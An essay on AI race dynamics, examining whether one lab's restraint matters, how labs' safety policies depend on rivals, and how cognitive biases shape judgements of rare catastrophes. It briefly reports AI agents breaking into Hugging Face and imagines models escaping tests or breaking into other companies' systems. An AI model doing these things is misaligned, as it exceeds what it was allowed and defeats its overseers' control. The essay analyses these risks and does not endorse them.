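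A newcomer with better safety might help. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that more firms make the race riskier, but they make an exception for a government-backed project designed to put safety ahead of speed. According to UChicago Harris, such a project could encourage private competitors to be more cautious. The exception doesn't cover a private lab that has to keep up with its rivals to stay in business, however careful its founders are.

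We cannot tell from the labs' history how much each one sped up the others. Because AI was becoming profitable, other companies might have entered if these founders had stayed out. But the question matters by the founders' own reasoning, since Amodei now believes that slowing down by even a year or two before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. If Anthropic's work has brought those levels a year closer, it may have used up the time he now wants.

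Amodei has a partial answer. He writes that when people first proposed a pause in 2023, AI systems were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of strong ones, and studying them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. If he is right, extra time would have helped researchers far less then than it would now, and speeding up in the early years did little harm. This is a better defense of what Anthropic did in 2023 than of what it has done since the summer of 2026, when, by his own account, AI began to advance drastically faster.

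### What a place at the front buys

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) looked back on his decision to work on AI and rejected the idea that building it carries a fixed chance of disaster, like a roll of the dice. The risk depends on how developers train their models, what safeguards they add and whether they hold a model back when something looks wrong. A careful developer therefore makes its own models safer, and the "race to the top" is supposed to make other developers' models safer too.

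There is some evidence for that. In September 2023 Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out the precautions it would take as its models became more dangerous. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, such frameworks have since served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. A group without its own models could have written the same document, but it would have had no models to withhold.

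Fudenberg and Koh give another reason to want conscientious people among the leading AI developers. The firms in their main model count only their own losses. If they also counted some of society's, they could more easily keep to a slow pace together and would race in fewer situations.

But the more a lab's influence depends on being at the front, the faster it must move to keep that influence. Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but that a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners" or skip steps in its oversight.

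Some kinds of leadership slow a company down very little. In September Anthropic unilaterally committed to giving outside evaluators, such as METR, ongoing access much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Amodei called on governments to require the same of other frontier companies. The measure also weakens one part of his argument, because evaluators can study the most advanced models inside a lab without building any themselves.

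### What one lab's restraint achieves

If a lab's rivals would take its place, slowing down alone would achieve nothing. In two of the models, a lab that slows down alone does achieve something, though how much differs greatly between them.

According to UChicago Harris, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that when one company can convincingly commit to spending more on safety and moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too. This makes the race safer and can leave every participant better off. The paper's abstract says only that such commitments can improve welfare "in some environments".

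Gan finds that restraint by one lab achieves much less than a rule that applies to every lab. He holds fixed the share of computing power that one of three labs spends on capabilities and works out how the other two respond.

| Share spent by the restrained lab | Share spent by each rival | Chance of catastrophe | Chance if all three kept to the restrained lab's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no restraint) | 50% | 75% | 75% |
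| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

Even if one lab almost stops, the chance of catastrophe falls by only 18 percentage points, about a quarter of what the common rule achieves. Gan's formula for the total danger implies that about 14 of those points come from the restrained lab itself adding far less danger, and about four from its rivals slowing down.

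Whether rivals slow down depends on the size of the prize. When one of three labs drops back, the other two have a better chance of winning. This gives them reasons to slow down, because they have more to lose from a catastrophe and extra speed adds proportionately less to what they can already expect. But they are also in a closer contest with each other, where a month's lead counts for more. A little restraint by one lab makes the other two slow down if the prize is worth more than three times what each lab would keep anyway, and speed up if it is worth less. In Gan's main figures, the prize is worth exactly three times as much, so a little restraint has no effect on the others.

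The two papers are therefore compatible. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues show that restraint can spread, and Gan shows that it may not spread far. Neither supports the idea that one lab's decision makes no difference. In Gan's model, one lab's decision to stop prevents a catastrophe in 18 cases out of 100. But the model treats all three labs as equally dangerous at a given speed. If the lab that stops is the safest of the three, stopping achieves less because its work was adding less danger.

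By Gan's formulas, a lab that cuts its share to 0.06 per cent also reduces its chance of winning the prize from one in three to about 1 per cent. Even counting its better chance of survival, it ends up about a fifth worse off than if it had raced. A lab would choose restraint only if it cared about other people, as the labs that make the replaceability argument say they do.

### Promises that depend on rivals

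Both OpenAI and Anthropic have written the argument into their safety policies.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allowed the company to lower its safeguards if another developer released a highly capable system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI first had to confirm rigorously that this had happened, then judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also had to announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

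These conditions rule out simply copying a reckless rival. But staying more protective than the rival may mean little if the rival has few protections. The condition about overall risk has a similar weakness, because the more danger a rival has already created, the easier it is to argue that a little more makes no meaningful difference. If every lab had such a clause, one careless release could lower standards throughout the industry.

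Anthropic replaced a promise about its own conduct with one about the industry. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless the company had measures to keep the risks "below acceptable levels". In February 2026 the company dropped its pledge to pause. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quoted one executive as saying that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead".

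Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, gives the replaceability argument as the reason for the change. If one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and more careful companies could no longer do their safety work. The policy says this situation "has not yet arisen" but is likely enough to prepare for.

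The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do in any case from what it thinks every developer should do. The difference is clearest for AI that could replace all of Anthropic's own research scientists and engineers at a comparable cost. Anthropic recommends that any developer of such an AI make a strong argument that the AI does not have dangerous goals, or is otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe on its own. Its own plans are to log and analyse all critical AI development work, test its models' alignment systematically, and publish the findings after at least one outside expert has reviewed them. It says it "cannot unilaterally and unconditionally commit" to the industry recommendations, but it undertakes to follow them where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing so.

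This last promise suits a stag hunt, in which each side wants to cooperate if the other does. But if every lab made the same promise, all of them could race without breaking it, because none could be confident that the others would cooperate. OpenAI's clause permits a lower standard when a rival behaves badly, while Anthropic's requires a higher one when rivals behave well.

Anthropic has since paused the general release of new advanced models without waiting for anyone else to do the same. Amodei announced the pause on 30 November and said it was meant to let safety and security measures keep up, according to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The pause is too recent to show how rivals will respond. It costs Anthropic sales but may not slow its research, since a lab can train a model and use it internally without releasing it.

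### When the most optimistic lab decides

Labs that fear each other are one source of danger. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), by Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg, describes another, which arises even if nobody is competing and everyone involved wants only what is best for the world. When several parties can each take a risky step alone, the one with the most favourable opinion of it decides for all of them.

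Suppose releasing a certain model would do harm, with a true value of −1. Each lab estimates the value separately and releases the model if its estimate is above zero. The estimates are right on average, but their random errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so about two-thirds of the estimates fall between −2 and 0.

A lab wrongly releases the model if its error is greater than +1, which happens 16 per cent of the time. It correctly holds back the other 84 per cent of the time. The chance that five labs all hold back is 0.84 to the fifth power, or about 42 per cent, so the chance that at least one releases the model is about 58 per cent.

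| Number of labs | Chance that at least one goes ahead | Average estimate of the most optimistic lab |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | −1.00 |
| 3 | 40% | −0.15 |
| 5 | 58% | +0.16 |
| 10 | 82% | +0.54 |

With five labs, the most optimistic one will on average think the release is slightly beneficial. More labs mean more chances for someone to make a large mistake, even if nobody has become more reckless or worse at judging.

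The replaceability argument can spread one lab's mistake to others. A lab that rightly thinks a model harmful may expect a more optimistic rival to release one anyway, and so release its own first. BlueDot Impact describes this as a feedback loop. A fully informed and worried developer cuts corners because "my deployment would be less dangerous than theirs", and this may lead the others to cut more.

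Bostrom and his co-authors suggest several remedies. The parties can pool their evidence before anyone acts, or follow the group's judgement over their own. A party acting alone can reason that its decision matters only if nobody else has gone ahead, which probably means that it is the most optimistic and has made an error. It should then require a higher estimate before acting. If all five labs in the example waited for an estimate above about 0.8 instead of zero, the chance of a harmful release would fall from 58 per cent back to 16 per cent. If only one lab did so, the chance would fall only to 52 per cent.

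The example exaggerates the problem if the labs make the same errors. They read the same research, hire one another's staff and test their models in similar ways. If the correlation between their errors were 0.5, the chance that at least one of five would go ahead would be about 41 per cent. If their errors were identical, it would be 16 per cent, as with a single lab. Identical errors would remove the curse but leave the original risk of a mistake, and no lab could correct the others.

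Some risky steps are also worth taking. If the true value were +1, a single lab would wrongly hold back 16 per cent of the time, while five labs would almost never all hold back. But if harmful and beneficial models were equally common, five labs that could each go ahead without the others' agreement would still produce the wrong result 29 per cent of the time, compared with 16 per cent for a single lab.

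The bias reverses when any party can veto a step. Suppose a joint pause would be good for everyone, with a value of +1, but needs the agreement of all five labs. Each would agree 84 per cent of the time, so all five would agree only 42 per cent of the time. Honest differences of opinion can therefore block a beneficial pause, just as they can lead to a dangerous release.

### If the worried staff resign

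A similar selection can happen inside a company. Suppose a hundred researchers' estimates of the chance of catastrophe are spread evenly from 0 to 40 per cent, with an average of 20 per cent. If everyone whose estimate is above 30 per cent resigns, the average among the 75 who remain is 15 per cent, although nobody has changed their mind.

Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed about the danger, but Coxon left and Hubinger stayed. The Next Web calls the reasoning that keeps people there a trap, because stopping "hands the frontier to whoever is least worried about it".

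Coxon and Hubinger may both have chosen well, because they did different jobs. Coxon worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, which gives a model most of its abilities. If Anthropic replaces him with someone almost as good, his leaving slows the company very slightly. If Hubinger left and his replacement were less worried or less able, the work on preventing a catastrophe would suffer. A worried person therefore has less reason to stay in a job making models more capable than in one making them safer, unless the first job also gives them a say in what the company does.

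Resigning also gives information to people outside. Coxon's announcement had more than 115 million views within about a day, and Hubinger and Marks confirmed parts of it. It was more believable because resigning cost him money. He told Axios that he had left after four months, two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, though he still held shares in OpenAI. Other resignations are less informative. Mrinank Sharma, the head of Anthropic's safeguards team, left in February 2026 with a letter warning of danger from AI and from "a whole series of interconnected crises", according to NE Herald's *'World in peril'* (2026). Commentators had to guess how much compromises on safety had contributed to his decision.

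Many OpenAI staff who worried about the risks of AI have already left. Some founded Anthropic, and the leaders of the Superalignment team resigned in 2024. Yet in 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist warned that no lab could responsibly continue at top speed for much longer. Either enough worried people had stayed, or some of those who remained had become worried because of the evidence.

Coxon asked his former colleagues to consider more than leaving. According to Nolan, he asked whether they should keep working without protest because "it's happening anyway" or "call for different conditions". One researcher has little power to win such conditions, because a rich company can hire another. Several hundred who threatened to stop work unless conditions changed would be very hard to replace, but each would have to trust the others to carry out the threat.

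## How people judge rare and very large harms

A researcher will threaten to stop work only if she thinks the danger is serious enough. In most models of an AI race, developers know the chance of a catastrophe and weigh it correctly against the prize. Real developers have to estimate the chance of an event that has never happened, and then decide how much it matters to them. The self-interest argument assumes they do both well.

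Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how mental rules of thumb (heuristics) and systematic errors (biases) affect this kind of judgement. Yudkowsky (2006) applied their findings to human extinction in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks*, which appeared as a book chapter in 2008. Yudkowsky, who later co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, accepts that the builders would suffer too, since even reckless scientists need a world to pursue their goals in. He concludes that if people destroy the world, they will probably do it by mistake.

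### Dangers that come easily to mind

People judge how common something is partly by how easily they can think of examples. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called this the availability heuristic. In a 1973 experiment, they asked people whether R is more often the first or third letter of an English word. Most said the first, because words like "rope" come to mind more easily than words like "park", but R is more often third. However, when Peter Sedlmeier, Ralph Hertwig and Gerd Gigerenzer tested a wider range of letters in 1998, they did not find the errors that availability predicts. Researchers have had more success repeating another of the 1973 experiments, in which people overestimated the number of women on a list if the women were more famous than the men.

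Availability may also distort how people judge risks. In 1978 Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues found that people thought accidents killed as many people as disease, though disease killed about 16 times as many. People also greatly overestimated rare causes of death. According to Yudkowsky, a later study of the deaths reported in two newspapers found that people's errors closely followed the coverage.

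Random mistakes may explain some of the overestimation. Erev and Marx (2023), in *Humans as intuitive classifiers*, point out that such mistakes push estimates of rare events upwards, because nobody can answer less than zero. Suppose 90 people correctly put a risk at 1 per cent and ten others pick a number between 0 and 100 at random. The average answer would be about 6 per cent, although nobody has a systematic fear of the event. The median, or middle answer, would hardly move, which makes it a better guide in surveys about extinction.

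Availability can also make people complacent. Yudkowsky cites research finding that people who live on flood plains tend to treat the worst flood they remember as the worst that can happen. Dams make this worse by stopping the small floods. People then build on the land the dams protect, and when a large flood comes, it does so much damage that the average yearly damage rises.

Developers may notice every small AI accident and still conclude that AI accidents are small. If so, small accidents may not give the warning of large ones that Yann LeCun and Rohin Shah both expect. A little evidence suggests that developers think in terms of recent incidents. *We are not Future-ready* (2025), a study based on interviews with AI developers in Europe, reports that a few of those who ranked a privacy risk highly then described a recent case. But they may have remembered the case because they already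 cared about the risk.

### Dread, liking and optimism

In 1987 the psychologist Paul Slovic reviewed a series of surveys in which people rated dozens of hazards on qualities such as how new or how controllable they were. The hazards differed mainly in how unfamiliar they were and how much people dreaded them. People felt the most dread about hazards that were uncontrollable, deadly and able to kill many at once. College students and members of the League of Women Voters ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while experts ranked it 20th. Researchers in other countries have found similar patterns, though critics such as Lennart Sjöberg argue that these patterns explain only a modest part of why some people fear a hazard more than other people do.

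An AI catastrophe would score high on both dread and unfamiliarity, so Slovic's findings suggest that the public would fear it more than its probability warrants. But the people who build AI are familiar with it and feel some control over it, so there is less reason to expect exaggerated fear from them.

The builders also like AI, which may affect how dangerous they think it is. In experiments by Melissa Finucane and colleagues in 2000, information that lowered people's opinion of a technology's benefits also made them think it riskier, though the information was not about risk. Psychologists call this the affect heuristic, because people seem to judge both risk and benefit from their general feeling about the thing. Financial analysts did the same with unfamiliar stocks, rating the ones they thought good as both safer and more profitable. With familiar stocks, they correctly expected higher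 returns to come with higher risk. Yudkowsky says he once made this mistake with AI. He expected more good from it than from any other technology, and did not worry about it until he had studied it in detail.

People also tend to be optimistic about themselves. In 1980 Neil Weinstein asked 258 college students to compare their chances of experiencing 42 events with those of their classmates. On average they thought they were more likely than others to experience the good events and less likely to experience the bad ones, especially when they believed they could control the outcome. AI developers have considerable control over their models, so their staff might be particularly prone to this optimism.

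Many later studies have found the same pattern, but Adam Harris and Ulrike Hahn argued in 2011 that people with accurate beliefs could produce much of it. Suppose four labs each have a 5 per cent chance of causing a disaster and a fifth has a 30 per cent chance. The average is 10 per cent, so four of the five labs can correctly say that they are safer than average. If a questionnaire doesn't let the fifth lab report how far above average its risk is, the labs will look too optimistic as a group.

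### Reading about a risk or living with it

How people learn about a rare event affects how much weight they give it. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron and colleagues gave 100 Israeli students choices between two options. Half the students read the possible outcomes and their odds. The other half saw two buttons and could test what each one paid as many times as they liked before making one choice for real money. Each choice below offers a sure thing or a gamble.

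| Choice | Took the gamble after reading the odds | Took the gamble after sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Lose 3 for sure, or a 10% chance of losing 32 | 36% | 72% |
| Win 3 for sure, or a 10% chance of winning 32 | 48% | 20% |
| Win 3 for sure, or an 80% chance of winning 4 | 36% | 88% |

The students who read the odds acted as though the rare outcome was more likely than it was, while those who sampled acted as though it was less likely. The first choice matters most for AI. The gamble usually loses nothing but occasionally loses a lot, and its average loss of 3.2 is slightly worse than the sure loss of 3. Most students who read the odds avoided the gamble, but most of those who sampled took it.

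The typical student pressed the buttons only 15 times in total, and many never saw the rare outcome. In the first choice, 12 of the 25 students who sampled saw the big loss less often than its true odds implied, and all 12 took the gamble. Of the 13 who saw it at least as often as the odds implied, only six took the gamble.

To see why small samples mislead people, take an event that has a 1 per cent chance of happening each time. The chance that it does not happen in 20 tries is

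0.99²⁰ = 0.818, or about 82 per cent.

If an event happens in 1 per cent of tries and a hundred people each try 20 times, about 82 of them will never see it, and may decide that it doesn't happen. Another 16 or 17 will see it once, in 5 per cent of their tries, and may think it five times as common as it is. One or two will see it more often. The average across the whole group matches the true rate, but most people see the event less often than that.

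| Number of tries | Chance of never seeing a 1% event | Chance of never seeing a 0.1% event |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 82% | 98% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% |
| 300 | 5% | 74% |
| 1,000 | less than 0.01% | 37% |

An uneventful record should reassure people a little. Suppose an engineer thinks it equally likely that every new model carries a 1 per cent risk of disaster and that none carries any. If the risk is real, the chance of 20 models without a disaster is 0.818. After such a run, she should therefore lower her belief in the risk from 50 per cent to 0.818/(0.818 + 1), or 45 per cent. If she lowers it to 10 per cent, she has given the record far too much weight. This calculation assumes that every model is equally dangerous. If each new model is more capable than the last, she can learn even less from the record of the weaker ones.

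### How robust is the gap?

The difference between choices from description and choices from experience is called the description-experience gap. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) pooled experiments with more than 6,000 participants and 70,000 choices. The gap averaged about 10 percentage points on one measure and 13 on another, much smaller than in the original experiment. It was larger for rarer events, and paying people according to their choices did not affect it.

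Some researchers had objected that the gap might be purely statistical. If people never see the rare event while sampling, then as far as they know it doesn't exist, so they are not giving it too little weight. *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* (Barron and Ursino, 2013) addressed this objection. Wulff and colleagues' review supports much of it, since small samples were the largest cause of the gap, and in about a third of cases people had never seen at least one of the possible outcomes. But some of the gap remained when researchers made sure people saw each outcome about as often as its odds implied.

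The gap also depends on which options people choose between. It was about 20 points when they chose between a gamble and a sure thing, but on one measure it nearly disappeared when they chose between two gambles. A lab that could stop the danger by holding back would be choosing between a gamble and something close to a sure thing. But a lab that expects its rivals to go ahead anyway faces a gamble whatever it does, so the gap may have little effect on its decision.

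In an experiment by Mason, Ludvig and colleagues (2023), reported in *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice*, people paid only slightly more attention to a rare bad outcome when it was also extreme. Participants chose repeatedly between losing 4 points for sure and a 10 per cent chance of losing 40, the worst outcome in the game. Once they had some experience, they took the gamble 79 per cent of the time. In another group, where the rare bad outcome was winning nothing, people took the gamble 91 per cent of the time. Laboratory losses are far less serious than death, so people may respond differently to the risk of a catastrophe.

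AI developers have both read the warnings and worked with the systems, and experience can outweigh a description even when people have both. Erev and Marx describe an experiment in which people who knew the odds chose 25 times between a sure win of 2 and a gamble that paid 101 with a 1 per cent chance and 1 otherwise. They took the gamble 55 per cent of the time in the first five rounds. After they began to see the results, the figure fell to 41 per cent, although the results added no information about the odds.

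### Do AI developers underrate the risk?

These experiments suggest that people who work every day with AI systems that have never failed badly will underestimate the risk of a catastrophe, while people who only read about such a catastrophe may overestimate the risk.

Nobody has tested this properly on AI developers. *The Perils of Agency* (2026) reports that developers of AI agents recognised risks tied directly to their own products better than they recognised wider harms to society. That fits the prediction, but the paper attributes the difference to a lack of guidance and the field's rapid change, which would produce the same pattern.

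There is slightly more evidence about people who learn from descriptions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compared 89 people's estimates of the risk before and after a Harvard event on whether AI could cause human extinction. Their estimates rose by an average of 6 percentage points. Of the 35 people who changed their answers, 29 raised them. The 15 people who had known only a little about the subject raised theirs by an average of 12 points. Hearing about a rare danger seems to make people take it more seriously, but the participants may also have heard good arguments and become more accurate.

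The prediction applies to people who have seen nothing go badly wrong, which describes fewer AI developers than it did before July 2026. Jakub Pachocki is alarmed by OpenAI's most advanced models even though he works with them, but he wrote his essay after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face.

It is hard to say how long the effect of such an incident will last. In Hertwig and colleagues' experiment, the outcomes students saw in the second half of their sampling predicted their choices better than those in the first half, which suggests that the memory of a bad outcome fades. But Erev and Marx report that in other experiments, three rounds after a rare outcome, people were least likely to act as though it would happen again, and they were most likely to do so 11 to 16 rounds after it.

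If people learn mainly from what happens often, frequent small penalties should influence them more than rare severe ones. Erev and Marx give the example of college exams. Cheating fell when supervisors stopped preparing evidence for harsh punishments and instead moved any student who looked around to the front row, which made the student lose about a minute. By the same reasoning, a developer may respond more to an insurance premium that it pays every year than to a small chance of a ruinous lawsuit.

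### Small chances treated as zero

Some people ignore an unlikely loss. In a laboratory experiment published in 1993, Gary McClelland, William Schulze and Don Coursey let people bid for insurance against losses of varying probability. When the loss was very unlikely, the bids fell into two groups. Some people offered nothing, and others offered much more than the average loss they faced.

The average bid in such a group can look sensible even when hardly anyone in it judges the risk well. This is a problem when each party can act alone. Suppose a model carries a 1 per cent risk of disaster, and half the labs treat this as zero while the other half treat it as 5 per cent. On average the labs overestimate the risk, but those that treat it as zero will release the model. This is another case of the unilateralist's curse, except that here the labs may all have seen the same correct figure.

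Later experiments have not settled how common this neglect is. Susan Laury and colleagues reported in 2009 that people bought more insurance against rare large losses than against common small ones when the average loss was the same. Outside the laboratory, many people refuse flood insurance even when government subsidies bring its price below the average damage.

### Numbers too large to feel

People who estimate the probability of a harm correctly may still misjudge its size. In the early 1990s William Desvousges and colleagues asked people how much they would pay for nets to stop migrating birds from drowning in uncovered oil ponds. One group read that the nets would save 2,000 birds a year, another 20,000 and a third 200,000. Their average answers were $80, $78 and $88. This is scope neglect, in which people's concern hardly grows as the harm gets larger. The usual explanation is that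 people picture a single exhausted bird covered in oil, however many birds are at risk.

The same happens with human deaths. In a survey about drinking water that Yudkowsky cites, people would pay $3.78 to remove one risk and $15.23, only four times as much, to remove a risk about 600 times as high.

The bird survey is an extreme case. Respondents were told that even 200,000 birds were only about 2 per cent of the population, so some may reasonably have regarded all three losses as small. Richard Carson's 1997 review lists many surveys in which people offered to pay more to prevent a larger harm. It is well established that people respond too weakly to scale, but they do not usually ignore it completely.

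Scope neglect affects people who care about others, including the founders who went into AI to make it safer, but not someone purely selfish, who counts only her own life. Those who care may feel that eight billion deaths are only somewhat worse than one million, though the number is 8,000 times as large. They may undervalue the benefits of AI in the same way, since a cure that saves a hundred million people will not feel a hundred times as good as one that saves a million.

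One way to correct for scope neglect is to ask about a small case first. Charities receive more for a group of children when they first ask donors what they would give to help one child. In *Unit Asking*, Karlsson, Hellström and colleagues replicated this result on a large scale and found that the method also worked for animals and the environment.

In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked 1,000 Americans how likely extinction this century would have to be before preventing it should be society's highest priority. The median answer was 20 per cent. It fell to 9.5 per cent among people who had first answered the same question about the death of everyone in a city of one million. Yet when those people compared extinction with problems such as healthcare and homelessness, they gave it no higher priority than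 the other participants did.

In another experiment, Coleman and colleagues taught people to multiply the probability of a harm by its size. The training did not change their priorities either, but it lowered their median estimate of the chance of extinction from 12 per cent to 5 per cent. Training people to reason more carefully about a risk can therefore make them less worried about it.

### How much worse is extinction?

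The philosopher Derek Parfit asked people to compare peace, a war that kills nearly everyone and a war that kills everyone. He thought the second war was far worse than the first, because it would also destroy humanity's whole future, but he expected most people to disagree. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) tested this prediction with a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of people and one that kills 100 per cent. The table gives the share of participants who thought going from 80 to 100 per cent was worse than going from no catastrophe to 80 per cent.

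| Version of the question | British sample | American sample |
|---|---|---|
| People die | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras die | 44% | 35% |
| People become unable to have children | 47% | 29% |
| People die, with a reminder about the long-term future | 50% | 39% |
| People die, and the future would otherwise be extremely good | 77% | 67% |

Parfit was right about most people. More people thought extinction was uniquely bad when the victims were zebras, or when the question mentioned the future. When the question was about people becoming unable to have children, the American result was not statistically significant. Schubert and colleagues infer that people focus on the immediate victims and forget the long-term future. Of the 28 people who already considered reducing such risks the most important cause, 24 thought extinction was uniquely bad without being reminded of the future.

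The majority's answer is the one that a selfish person would give. She faces an 80 per cent chance of death in the smaller catastrophe and certain death in the larger one, so the first 80 points matter four times as much to her as the last 20. The answers therefore do not show that people misjudge their own interests. The study does suggest that developers who think as most people do will give little weight to future generations, who bear part of the externality, unless someone reminds them to.

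### When nobody can learn from the disaster

Jonathan Wiener, an American law professor, calls societies' neglect of very rare catastrophes the "tragedy of the uncommons". In *The tragedy of the uncommons*, Wiener (2016) contrasts it with the tragedy of the commons, in which people ruin something they share, such as the fish in a lake. Societies can solve a tragedy of the commons by learning from experience, which helps them organise collective action, according to CSER's *The Tragedy of the Uncommons*, a summary of a lecture he gave for the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Boat owners can watch their catches fall and agree on a quota before the last fish is gone. But people cannot wait to see an extinction before they take precautions against it.

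Wiener thinks the inability to learn from experience is a better reason for precaution than uncertainty, which people often cite. We are uncertain about many things that we can safely try and then correct. He also warns that precautions against one catastrophe can make another more likely. The replaceability argument is a similar claim about careful labs that stop work.

Wiener observes that experts worry more than the public about very rare catastrophes, which is the reverse of Slovic's finding about nuclear power. His observation can be consistent with the prediction that people who work closely with a technology will underrate its dangers, because experts learn about risks in different ways. Someone who studies pandemics or asteroid strikes learns about the worst cases from descriptions, such as calculations and historical records. An engineer who runs a system every day learns mostly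 from its behaviour. Some AI researchers do both, so it is unclear from the psychology whether they will underrate the dangers.

### Biases in both directions

Critics of the AI companies can use this research to argue that developers underestimate the danger, and developers can use it to argue that their critics exaggerate it. Extinction may seem unlikely because nobody remembers one, but many people remember *The Terminator*, which may make it seem more likely. People may also underestimate the danger because they love AI, or overestimate it because they hate AI.

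Adding detail to a story can make it seem more likely. Tversky and Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations, and another group how likely it was that this would happen and that the Soviet Union would invade Poland. The second group gave the higher probability, although two events together can't be more likely than one of them alone. Detail could likewise make an account of how AI might take over seem too plausible, and it could do the same for a plan to keep AI safe. But people underestimate the chance that at least one of several unlikely things will happen. If seven independent dangers each have a 10 per cent chance of happening, the chance that at least one of them happens is 52 per cent.

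Overconfidence can also make people overestimate danger. In one study, doctors examined 1,531 patients with a cough. They gave the patients they thought most likely to have pneumonia an average 88 per cent chance of having it, but fewer than 20 per cent of those patients did.

Hertwig and colleagues illustrate their result with vaccination. Parents who look up a childhood vaccine may read that about 1 child in 14,000 has a seizure afterwards. Doctors know the same figure, but they have also vaccinated many children and seldom seen a seizure. If parents give the seizures too much weight and doctors give them too little, that explains why they disagree, but whether vaccination is a good idea still depends on how many children the vaccine protects. The description-experience gap could also explain why an AI engineer and a worried reader disagree, but it doesn't show whose estimate is closer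 to the truth.

Yudkowsky saw this problem and ended his chapter with a warning about accusing other people of bias. He advised anyone who suspects an opponent of a psychological error to begin with the opponent's factual errors, because he thought the psychology didn't matter if there were none.

### What would show that an estimate is too low

Researchers could check how well developers predict events that do happen. In experiments by Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa, people estimated quantities such as America's egg production by giving a range they were 98 per cent sure contained the true figure. The true figure fell outside the range in 426 of 1,000 answers, when it should have done so in about 20. In a second experiment, training reduced the share from 34 per cent to 19 per cent.

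Developers could take a similar test on AI. They could list 100 serious but survivable incidents, such as a model escaping from a test or breaking into another company's computers, and give each a 1 per cent chance of happening within a year. If the estimates were right, about one incident should happen in that year. If the incidents were also independent, five or more would happen in only about one year in 300. So if five happened in the first year, that would be good evidence that the developers underestimate such risks. Their estimates of the risk of extinction could still be sound, but would be harder to defend.

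Researchers could also ask developers to estimate the risk before and after each new model. If someone's estimate fell much faster than an uneventful record justifies, like that of the engineer who went from 50 to 10 per cent after 20 models, researchers could detect the error without knowing the true risk.

In other cases the evidence has to be technical. Before the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954, physicists predicted an explosion equal to between 4 and 8 million tonnes of TNT. The bomb produced 15 million, because they had overlooked a reaction in one form of lithium. A psychologist might have noticed beforehand that they were too confident, but only someone who understood the physics could have told them their estimate was too low.

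## How likely developers, other experts and the public think a catastrophe is

The second premise of the self-interest argument is that the builders can foresee a catastrophe. Some of them have said publicly how likely they think one is, as have thousands of researchers, forecasters and members of the public. Their answers range from almost zero to near certainty, partly because they answered different questions. Some estimated the chance of human extinction and others the chance of a million deaths, whether by 2030, by 2100 or with no deadline.

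### People at the AI companies

When Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic wrote that he and his colleagues "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". Axios reported that he put the chance at more than 10 per cent within the next decade and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. He thought the risk from current models was low, according to *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026).

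Most of the other well-known estimates are older or undated. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Dario Amodei's estimate of a 10 to 25 per cent chance that "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists Elon Musk at 10 to 30 per cent, Geoffrey Hinton at 10 to 20 per cent, Yoshua Bengio at 20 per cent and Yann LeCun at less than 0.01 per cent. LeCun's estimate is at least a thousand times lower than those of Hinton and Bengio, with whom he shared the Turing Award. The list mixes estimates of extinction and of lesser disasters, but that can't explain a gap this large.

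These are the opinions of a few prominent people. *Pacing the Frontier* has many more signatories, but only people who agree with a petition sign it, so it doesn't show what a typical employee thinks.

### AI researchers

The big surveys cover people who publish research on AI, many of them at universities. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading conferences or in a leading journal for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* in October 2023. One question was about the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5 per cent, and the average was higher, at 16.2 per cent, because some people gave very large figures. The middle 90 per cent of answers ran from 0 to 70 per cent, according to *Large language models put existential risk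 from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026).

Only 15 per cent of the researchers contacted took part, and those worried about AI may have been more likely to answer. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the organisers tried to limit this by paying people to take part and by sending an invitation that said the survey was about "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. Respondents who had thought little or not at all about smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5 per cent.

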